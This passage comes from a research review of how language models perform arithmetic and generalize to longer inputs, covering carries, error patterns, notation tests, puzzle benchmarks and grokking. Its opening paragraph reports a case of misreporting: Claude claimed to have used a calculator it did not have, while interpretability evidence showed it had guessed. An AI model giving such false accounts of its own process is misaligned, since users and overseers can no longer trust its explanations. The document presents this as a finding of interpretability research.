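Claude's written steps were sometimes more accurate. When it worked out the square root of 0.64 as part of a longer problem, the graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as it had written. But when it needed the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph suggested that it had guessed. We therefore cannot tell from the wording of a model's account whether it describes the arithmetic correctly.

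### Heuristics or an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do not use a robust algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an algorithm in largely the same models. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the first describes single neurons and the second describes what those neurons compute together.

A neuron that is active whenever a + b ends in 5 counts as a heuristic in a catalogue of neurons, but a unit that responded to one position on the circle with a period of 10 would behave the same way. In toy networks for modular addition, each unit likewise supports only some of the answers, yet all the units together can get every sum right. A list of the patterns that neurons respond to is therefore not enough to determine whether the patterns belong to a larger system.

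The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues do not settle this either, because they show that neurons matter for the sums they respond to, which both accounts predict. Their error analysis is more informative. The problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. If the model had memorised many separate rules, we might expect it to fail on problems where too few rules apply.

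To test the larger system more directly, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons with values calculated from the line and the circles, and set all other neurons to their averages. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with those neurons' real inputs. One formula therefore accounts for most of what these neurons do, so "bag" is too loose a word for GPT-J. It may suit Llama better, because the formula fits less well there and some neurons respond to patterns not seen in GPT-J.

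Neither account describes exact addition. GPT-J got 80.5% of the two-digit sums right and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. GPT-J also represents three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, so there is little reason to expect one rule for numbers of every size. Beckmann and Queloz argue more generally that crude and systematic mechanisms can exist side by side in one model. They think researchers should ask which mechanisms handle a particular task rather than whether the model as a whole understands. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that there is still no unified account of arithmetic.

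### Digits and carries

Some evidence suggests that models also treat the digits of a number separately. Yan (2025) reports in *Addition in Four Movements* that Levy and Geva found a separate group of neurons for each decimal position, which could explain why models often get just one digit wrong. This is compatible with the helix, where a number's place on the circle with a period of 10 gives its last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal notation works like a set of circles with periods of 10, 100 and so on.

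Yan used linear probes to find out when different kinds of information become readable in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers:

| Information | Where it becomes readable |
|---|---|
| Form of the expression, such as a + b or a + a | Early layers, and by about layer 14 for four-digit numbers |
| Whether each column produces a carry | Nearly perfect by layer 19 |
| The sum as a whole | Nearly perfect from layer 19 |
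| Each digit of the sum | High accuracy after about layer 28 |
| The answer as the top prediction | Between layers 23 and 31 |

This order differs from column addition, in which a person finds the digits one at a time and has the whole sum only at the end. The probes for carries also do not prove that the model carries, because if its internal state contains both numbers and their sum, the carries can be worked out from those. In 36 + 59 = 95, for example, the last digit of the answer is smaller than 6, which can only happen if the units column carried.

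Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, give stronger evidence about carries in a model that has to write each digit separately. They asked Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers. Like Quirke and Barez's network, the model writes the answer from left to right and has to work out each carry in advance. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it down. With r₁ as the total of the next column to the right, r₂ as the total of the one after that, and so on, this quantity is

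Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. For the hundreds digit, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of the answer.

An exact adder would never make a mistake in this rounding. Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise, which would make errors cluster where Φ is close to a whole number. The errors did cluster there, and the best fit put the standard deviation of the noise at about 0.05. At that level, the predicted chance of a wrong carry is almost zero when Φ is 1.51, about 2% at 1.90 and about 34% at 1.98. The formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate.

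This account would also make long chains of carries difficult. Φ for the hundreds digit is 1.00 in 445 + 555 and 0.99 in 444 + 555. Only the first sum needs a carry, so a small error in estimating Φ could produce the wrong digit. Quirke and Barez's one-layer network failed on the first sum for a different reason: it did not use the units digits to compute the hundreds digit.

Wen and colleagues tested the account by pushing the model's internal state toward a higher or lower carry. This changed the digit it wrote, and a smaller push was enough when Φ was close to a whole number. They also used probes to read the column total and the carry from the model, then rebuilt each digit from the two. Replacing the probe's carry with the true one made 96.0% of the digits correct, compared with 90.5% when they replaced the column total instead. The carry is therefore the weaker part of the calculation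 in Qwen3-4B, unlike in GPT-J, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that carrying caused the errors. The findings do not contradict each other, because the two models received very different problems and split numbers into tokens differently.

### Errors in multiplication

In October 2026, Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested in *Close enough?* whether the same noise explains mistakes in multiplication. They gave five small open models 16,991 problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. For Qwen3.5-2B, the noise formula described the errors on two-digit problems worse than a constant error rate. The larger carries in multiplication may hide any simple pattern.

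Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the correct one were both odd or both even 92.7% of the time. If the correct digit was 4, for instance, the model tended to write 2 or 6 rather than 3 or 5. Random guessing would give 44.4%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one instead.

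| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Results from Bolton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models keep track of parity more reliably than of the exact digit. A strong wave with a period of 2 would allow this, but over whole numbers it would show only whether the last digit is odd or even, so the model would need a separate wave for the tens digit. This is plausible in Qwen, which writes each digit as its own token. Gemma also writes each digit separately and shows no parity effect, but it got so few of the longer products right that it may have been close to guessing. Bolton and colleagues looked only at the models' answers, and they propose using probes and activation patching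 to test whether the models contain such a signal.

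## Do the findings from toy tasks hold for frontier models?

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose language models at a given time, can multiply 20-digit numbers, but the small transformers that Bai and colleagues trained on answers alone got only about 1% of four-digit products right. Four differences could explain this gap, and each can remove a failure without changing what a network computes in one pass through its layers.

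Frontier models learn from vast amounts of mixed text and code, which may include long sums, so their training data may already cover lengths that seem new to an outsider. They also write out a chain of thought, which breaks one long calculation into many short ones. Small transformers likewise learned parity easily once they wrote down the running result after each bit. With tools, a model can write a program to do the arithmetic. Scale also helps, because more layers let a model carry out more steps in a single pass.

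### Addition in unfamiliar symbols

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can still add when the digits are written as different symbols. They generated 100,000 sums of two numbers, each below 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹), and replaced every digit with a letter in some of them. In one version, u stands for 0, d for 1, a for 2 and so on, so 289 + 173 = 462 becomes arc + dyi = hea. The prompt listed the sum of every pair of letters, told the model to add column by column and carry, and gave two worked examples.

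| Model | Accuracy with digits | Accuracy with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81% | 7.51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with extended reasoning | 99.16% | 55.99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92% | 16.14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.07% | 5.97% |
| GPT-4o | 93.39% | 9.59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.63% | 4.01% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.19% | 27.19% |
| ERNIE-Speed-8K | 73.78% | 0.29% |

The paper's abstract reports scores of 73.8% to 99.8% with digits and at most 7.5% with letters for 12 leading models, which it does not list. The full results cover more than 40 models and variants, several of which scored above 7.5% with letters.

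One objection is that people also slow down and make mistakes in a new notation, which doesn't mean they can't add. A person could translate the letters into digits, add them and translate the answer back, but the prompt told the models to work with the letters.

*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) let models translate the notation and used shorter sums of three to five digits. When meaningless strings of letters replaced the digits, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek V3 answered every sum correctly, DeepSeek R1 answered 96% correctly and GPT-4o 94%. New notation alone therefore does not stop these models from adding short numbers.

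Accuracy fell when the new symbols were words that together formed a question. In one prompt, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071. On prompts like this, o1 scored 94% and V3 88%, but GPT-4o and R1 scored only 40%. GPT-4o always attempted the sum instead of answering the question, so its errors came from the translation or the arithmetic. Each score is based on five sums, each repeated ten times.

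Accuracy also depends on the length of the numbers. In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B got 29% of sums written in letters right when the numbers had up to three digits, and almost none when they were longer. Training it on letter sums raised this to 97% for up to three digits and 23% for seven to nine, but it still got none right above 12 digits. It then scored zero on sums in ordinary digits, possibly because it kept answering in letters. Training on ordinary digits instead raised accuracy on those sums to 97% and left the letter score at zero. The model's skill in one notation did not carry over to the other, much as Charton's networks learned different rules for greatest common divisors in different number bases.

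### Does A + B equal B + A?

Yan and colleagues also checked whether the order of the two numbers affected the answer, but only in seven Llama and Qwen models. With random sampling turned off, Llama 3.1 8B got one order right and the other wrong for 13,324 of 50,000 pairs (27%), by the looser of two criteria.

The rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gets A + B right but B + A wrong is weak evidence about whether it has learned that order does not matter, because the model got only 43% of sums right. If its errors on the two orders were independent, it would get A + B right and B + A wrong for 0.43 × 0.57 of the pairs, or about 25%. General unreliability could therefore produce a similar rate.

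The stricter criterion is more informative because it counts only pairs that the model added correctly in one order and incorrectly in the other in all ten repeats. With ordinary sampling, Llama 3.1 8B had six such pairs and Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771 (3.5%). The order of the numbers in those pairs consistently affected whether the larger model was right, which could not happen in an exact adder.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether accuracy falls steadily as numbers get longer. In many models it dropped at four to six digits and recovered at eight to ten, which they take as a sign of separate habits for different lengths. The pattern varies between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy levelled off at about 79% from 9 to 13 digits and then fell further.

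All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56% with letters, and the DeepSeek-trained Llama outperformed Llama 3.3, which suggests that training models to reason at length helps. It is an open question whether frontier models of late 2026 would pass the letter test.

### Sums of 1,000 digits

When numbers are written in ordinary digits, the newest models make errors only on very long sums. In October 2026, Mohsenvand compared Sketchpad, which adds by reading three cells of a grid at a time, with ten language models. The test had 100 sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and 120 products of numbers with two to 20 digits. Each model tried each problem once. The frontier models could use up to 32,768 tokens, including reasoning.

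| Model | Sums, 10–100 digits (60) | Sums, 300 digits (20) | Sums, 1,000 digits (20) | Products (120) | Total (220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 | 199 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 54 | 7 | 0 | 107 | 168 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 82 | 121 |

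Sketchpad got all 220 right. The differences between the top two language models are too small to mean much with one attempt per problem.

Nine of Gemini's 13 failures, and most failures of the open-weight models, came from running out of tokens rather than giving a wrong answer. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never ran out. When they failed, they gave complete answers that looked like their correct ones but differed from the true sum in between one and 637 digits. A single missed carry usually changes only a few digits, so hundreds of wrong digits suggest that the model dropped or repeated a digit and shifted the rest, although the comparison does not establish this.

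These errors look different from the sudden failures of small networks. Barman and colleagues trained a Llama-3.2-1B model on sums of up to 15 digits, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 0.1% when the sums had one or two more digits. Claude Opus 5.5 got 17 of 20 sums right at 1,000 digits. If its errors were independent from column to column, it made about one mistake in 6,000 columns. At that rate it would fail on about 0.3% of 20-digit sums, which a short test could easily miss.

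Chain of thought does not help every model. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 problems without it but only 3 with it, because it ran out of tokens on all the others.

### A limit on intermediate results?

Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that transformers have a hard limit on how many intermediate results they can keep track of. They gave seven models, from Llama 3 8B to Qwen3 235B, sums of single-digit products such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5. All seven were always right with up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30. Since the largest model failed at the same point as one of the smallest, Patil and colleagues attribute the limit to the architecture, which has no separate memory for intermediate results.

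The October comparison is strong evidence against a limit that applies to all transformers. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit products, and the top four models in the table got all 20 such problems right. A model that writes down its intermediate results also doesn't have to hold them all at once. The collapse may be a real limit of those seven models under those test conditions, but scale, training or a different way of working can evidently overcome it.

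A model can also avoid a difficulty by changing its method. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Haiku was always right when asked to add the same number up to 300 times, because it multiplied instead. Llama 3 8B failed at 25 or more repetitions.

### Puzzles that grow

A similar dispute concerns puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that the accuracy of models trained to reason at length collapses once a puzzle passes a certain size. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves n disks, one at a time, between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine.

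*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that listing every move tests how much a model can and will write out more than how well it reasons. The Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. In preliminary tests, Claude Opus 4, o3 and other models were asked instead for a short program that prints these moves, and they succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The program is a textbook example, so the models may have recalled it. Still, a correct program states the rule for every number of disks, which a list of moves can't do.

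A more damaging criticism concerned River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross a river with limits on who may be left together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that the original study included puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) confirmed this. Failures on those puzzles therefore reveal nothing about the models.

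Critics of the original study still have to explain some of its evidence. *The Illusion of Thinking* also found collapses on solvable puzzles with short solutions, such as a River Crossing puzzle with 11 moves. The collapse also remained when DeepSeek-R1 generated its output without random sampling. The *Comment* offers a plausible explanation for the collapses on short puzzles, that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, whereas other puzzles require a search among many options.

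Later studies try to separate knowing a method from carrying it out. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the optimal strategy in the prompt and records whether each error is a wrong move or a wrong description of the resulting position. It also compares having the model solve the whole puzzle in one context with showing it only the current position at each step, a restriction similar to Sketchpad's.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on circuits that require more and more steps. Without tools, both still collapsed on the deeper circuits. When they could write and run code, their success rate per step stayed much more stable. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes larger numbers from longer combinations of operations, and finds that code can slow the loss of accuracy under specific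 conditions.

### Length generalization after pretraining

Researchers can also test the C-RASP theory on larger models. It predicts that a transformer can extend a task to longer inputs if a version of C-RASP with position operations can express the task, and is likely to fail otherwise.

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) applied this theory to copying and to finding a token's neighbour. In "a b c b", for example, the token to the right of the first b is c. The theory predicts that a model will succeed if the query token occurs once or if the model must use the first occurrence, but fail if it must use the last of several. The predictions are the same for left and right neighbours, and for copying forwards and backwards.

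To test the predictions, they prompted Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with five examples, using inputs of 10 to 50 tokens. They also trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens.

| Task | Predicted to extend? | Prompted models | GPT-2 after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of a token that occurs once | Yes | Good to the right, worse to the left | Perfect |
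| Neighbour of the first occurrence | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Neighbour of the last occurrence | No | Poor | Accuracy falls |
| Copying without repeats | Yes | Good forwards, worse backwards | Perfect |
| Copying with repeats | No | Nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards | Accuracy falls |

After further training, GPT-2 matched the theory on every task, counting only runs in which the training loss reached zero. The prompted models matched it only partly, but both mismatches are compatible with the theory. They copied repeated tokens well, but 50 tokens is a short input for these models, and the theory concerns inputs longer than those in training. They retrieved first occurrences poorly, but a model may not have learned every task it could learn.

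Pretraining seems to explain the difference between forward and backward copying. In the pretrained models, induction heads, which copy what followed a token, are stronger than the heads that copy what came before it. Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying and barely affected backward copying, while disabling the other heads did the opposite. Further training strengthened the heads that each task needed, and the difference largely disappeared.

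Veitsman and colleagues then asked the prompted models to copy paragraphs of randomised Latin-like text, each about 500 tokens long. The models' errors almost always began at a token that was followed by different words elsewhere in the paragraph. Induction heads are unreliable at such points. The same models copied passages from new research papers perfectly, so meaningful text can hide the weakness. The researchers warn that it could matter for strings such as DNA sequences or the identifiers in computer code.

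### Better formats for chain of thought

Kraus and colleagues also tested their theory of chain of thought. It predicts that a fixed set of symbols limits how far a model can extend harder calculations, and that signposts and a record of changes should help.

The experiments used small transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on inputs of up to 30 items and tested on up to 60. For parity, recording changes let the networks handle inputs of twice the training length, while an ordinary chain of thought failed. When the task was to track rearrangements of five objects, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes helped further.

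The same formats generally helped three pretrained models, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B. Kraus and colleagues used ordinary numbers as signposts and gave the models five examples of the format. The formats helped more as the inputs grew from 10 to 30 items. In a separate test, the models had to give the final value of a variable in code without writing any steps. They did much better when each line had a comment such as "node_b: 1 -> 0", even though the code alone was enough to find the answer.

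These results support using the theory to guide prompt design, but they do not show that the theory's limit causes pretrained models to fail. A clearer format could help for other reasons, and the models had to learn the format from the prompt. On some prompts without signposts, the models scored below random guessing because they did not follow the instructions. Kraus and colleagues did not test frontier models, and their inputs were short by the standards of those models.

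### What pretraining adds

Cai and colleagues trained successive versions of SmolLM-360M on short problems, including sums and mazes. In the mazes, the model had to find the shortest path between two points. Later versions did better on longer sums and larger mazes.

The maze result is the more surprising of the two because the tokens for places in the maze were new to the model. Pretraining could not have taught the model anything about those tokens, so it must have provided something more general. In small networks trained from scratch on mazes, learning to search with backtracking also helped with finding the shortest path, and vice versa.

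In the addition experiments with small networks, this kind of transfer worked best when the maximum length of the related task was between half and twice that of the main task. Cai and colleagues speculate that pretraining may also help with other kinds of generalization, but they tested only length generalization, in a model far smaller than today's frontier models.

### Is there grokking in pretraining?

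If the toy results hold for language models, a model should first fit its training data and later begin to answer new questions of the same kind. This pattern, called grokking, is hard to look for in a language model. A toy network sees the same examples thousands of times, and the experimenter holds others back for testing. In pretraining, a language model sees most text about once, and nobody holds back a matching set of test problems.

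Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten saved versions of OLMoE, a model with seven billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low, and compared memorisation with performance on benchmarks in mathematics, code and general knowledge. The model memorised different groups of texts at different times, and its performance on related questions improved later, with longer delays for harder material, so there was no single jump.

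OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its parts. During the delay, the routes for different texts became more alike, even after the loss on those texts had stopped falling. This resembles the gradual change inside Nanda and colleagues' network before its accuracy jumped.

The method may exaggerate how sharp the jumps are. The researchers grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them correctly, so accuracy within each group had to rise suddenly. Only the delay is informative, and it depends on how they matched the questions to training texts. A low loss also doesn't prove memorisation, since the model can predict some texts accurately before training on them.

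Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two further objections. Li and colleagues trained each saved version to follow instructions before testing it, which could have affected the results, and they had no held-out set. Muckatira and colleagues used grammar tests, each of which pairs a correct sentence with a slightly different incorrect one, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". They treated the tests whose key phrase had not appeared word for word in the training text as the held-out set.

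In models of 35 to 130 million parameters, accuracy generally reached 80% sooner on phrases that had appeared than on those that had not. In the main 60-million-parameter model, randomly dividing the tests into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such a large delay. But the researchers chose their five kinds of grammar partly because each showed a measurable, statistically significant delay. A sixth kind met the other conditions but showed no delay.

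The phrases that appear in training probably also contain more common words, and a model may handle common words sooner for reasons unrelated to memorising the phrase. Random groups do not rule this out. The study shows that exposure to a phrase correlates with earlier success, but not that the model moves from a memorised solution to a general rule as the toy networks did. Nikankin and colleagues also saw no sign of such a switch in the later training of Pythia-6.9B.

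### The case for transfer

Veitsman and colleagues make the most direct case that toy findings apply to large models. They argue that pretraining strengthens some abilities but does not remove the architecture's limits on length. Their results from further training GPT-2 support this for tasks that the theory covers, and the copying errors of models with up to 70 billion parameters fit the same explanation. Kraus and colleagues also argue that the theory helps explain why written reasoning often fails on longer problems.

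The theory's original guarantee did not cover rotary encodings, which most language models use. Kraus and colleagues cite later work showing that C-RASP can also describe transformers with rotary encodings, so the predicted failures should apply to these models too.

Mohsenvand's theorem about the limits of finite tests applies to models that take their own earlier steps as input, as frontier models do when they write out their reasoning. Even a perfect score on long sums would therefore not guarantee correct answers at every length.

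Yan and colleagues go further and conclude that language models add by matching patterns and have not learned the rule. De Leeuw and colleagues similarly conclude that the models have no genuine capacity for reasoning. Toy tasks give a reason to doubt that the models' failures support these conclusions. Shintani's carry-flag networks failed on three-digit sums because they followed a different rule, and some of the networks that Huang and colleagues decompiled had orderly procedures that worked only up to the training length. Failure in a new format or at a new length shows that a model has not learned the intended rule in full, but the model may still follow a different or more limited rule.

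### The case against transfer

Veitsman and colleagues also acknowledge that a model trained on very long contexts has a very large in-distribution range, so failures beyond it may never matter in practice. This is one of the best arguments against their own position, and they leave the question open. Kraus and colleagues make a related point about their signposts. In theory a model needs an unlimited supply, but a real model has a fixed context window, and half as many signposts as the window has tokens would be enough.

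The *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* argues that a model's success can depend on the output requested. A model that fails to list thousands of moves may still be able to write the program that generates them. Someone who uses the whole system may need only the program. The toy results would then describe one component accurately but predict little about the system's answers.

Cai and colleagues' results suggest that pretrained networks can learn more than networks trained from scratch. After training on the same short problems, models did better on longer ones if they had first been pretrained on more text. Many toy studies start from random weights, so their failure rates may not carry over to pretrained models, even where the same kinds of failure do.

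Finally, model architectures are changing. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model inside Sketchpad, uses full attention in only six of its 24 layers. The other 18 use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that keeps a running summary of the input. Veitsman and colleagues note that recurrent models may have different abilities and limits from transformers, so predictions based on attention alone may not hold for hybrids like this one.
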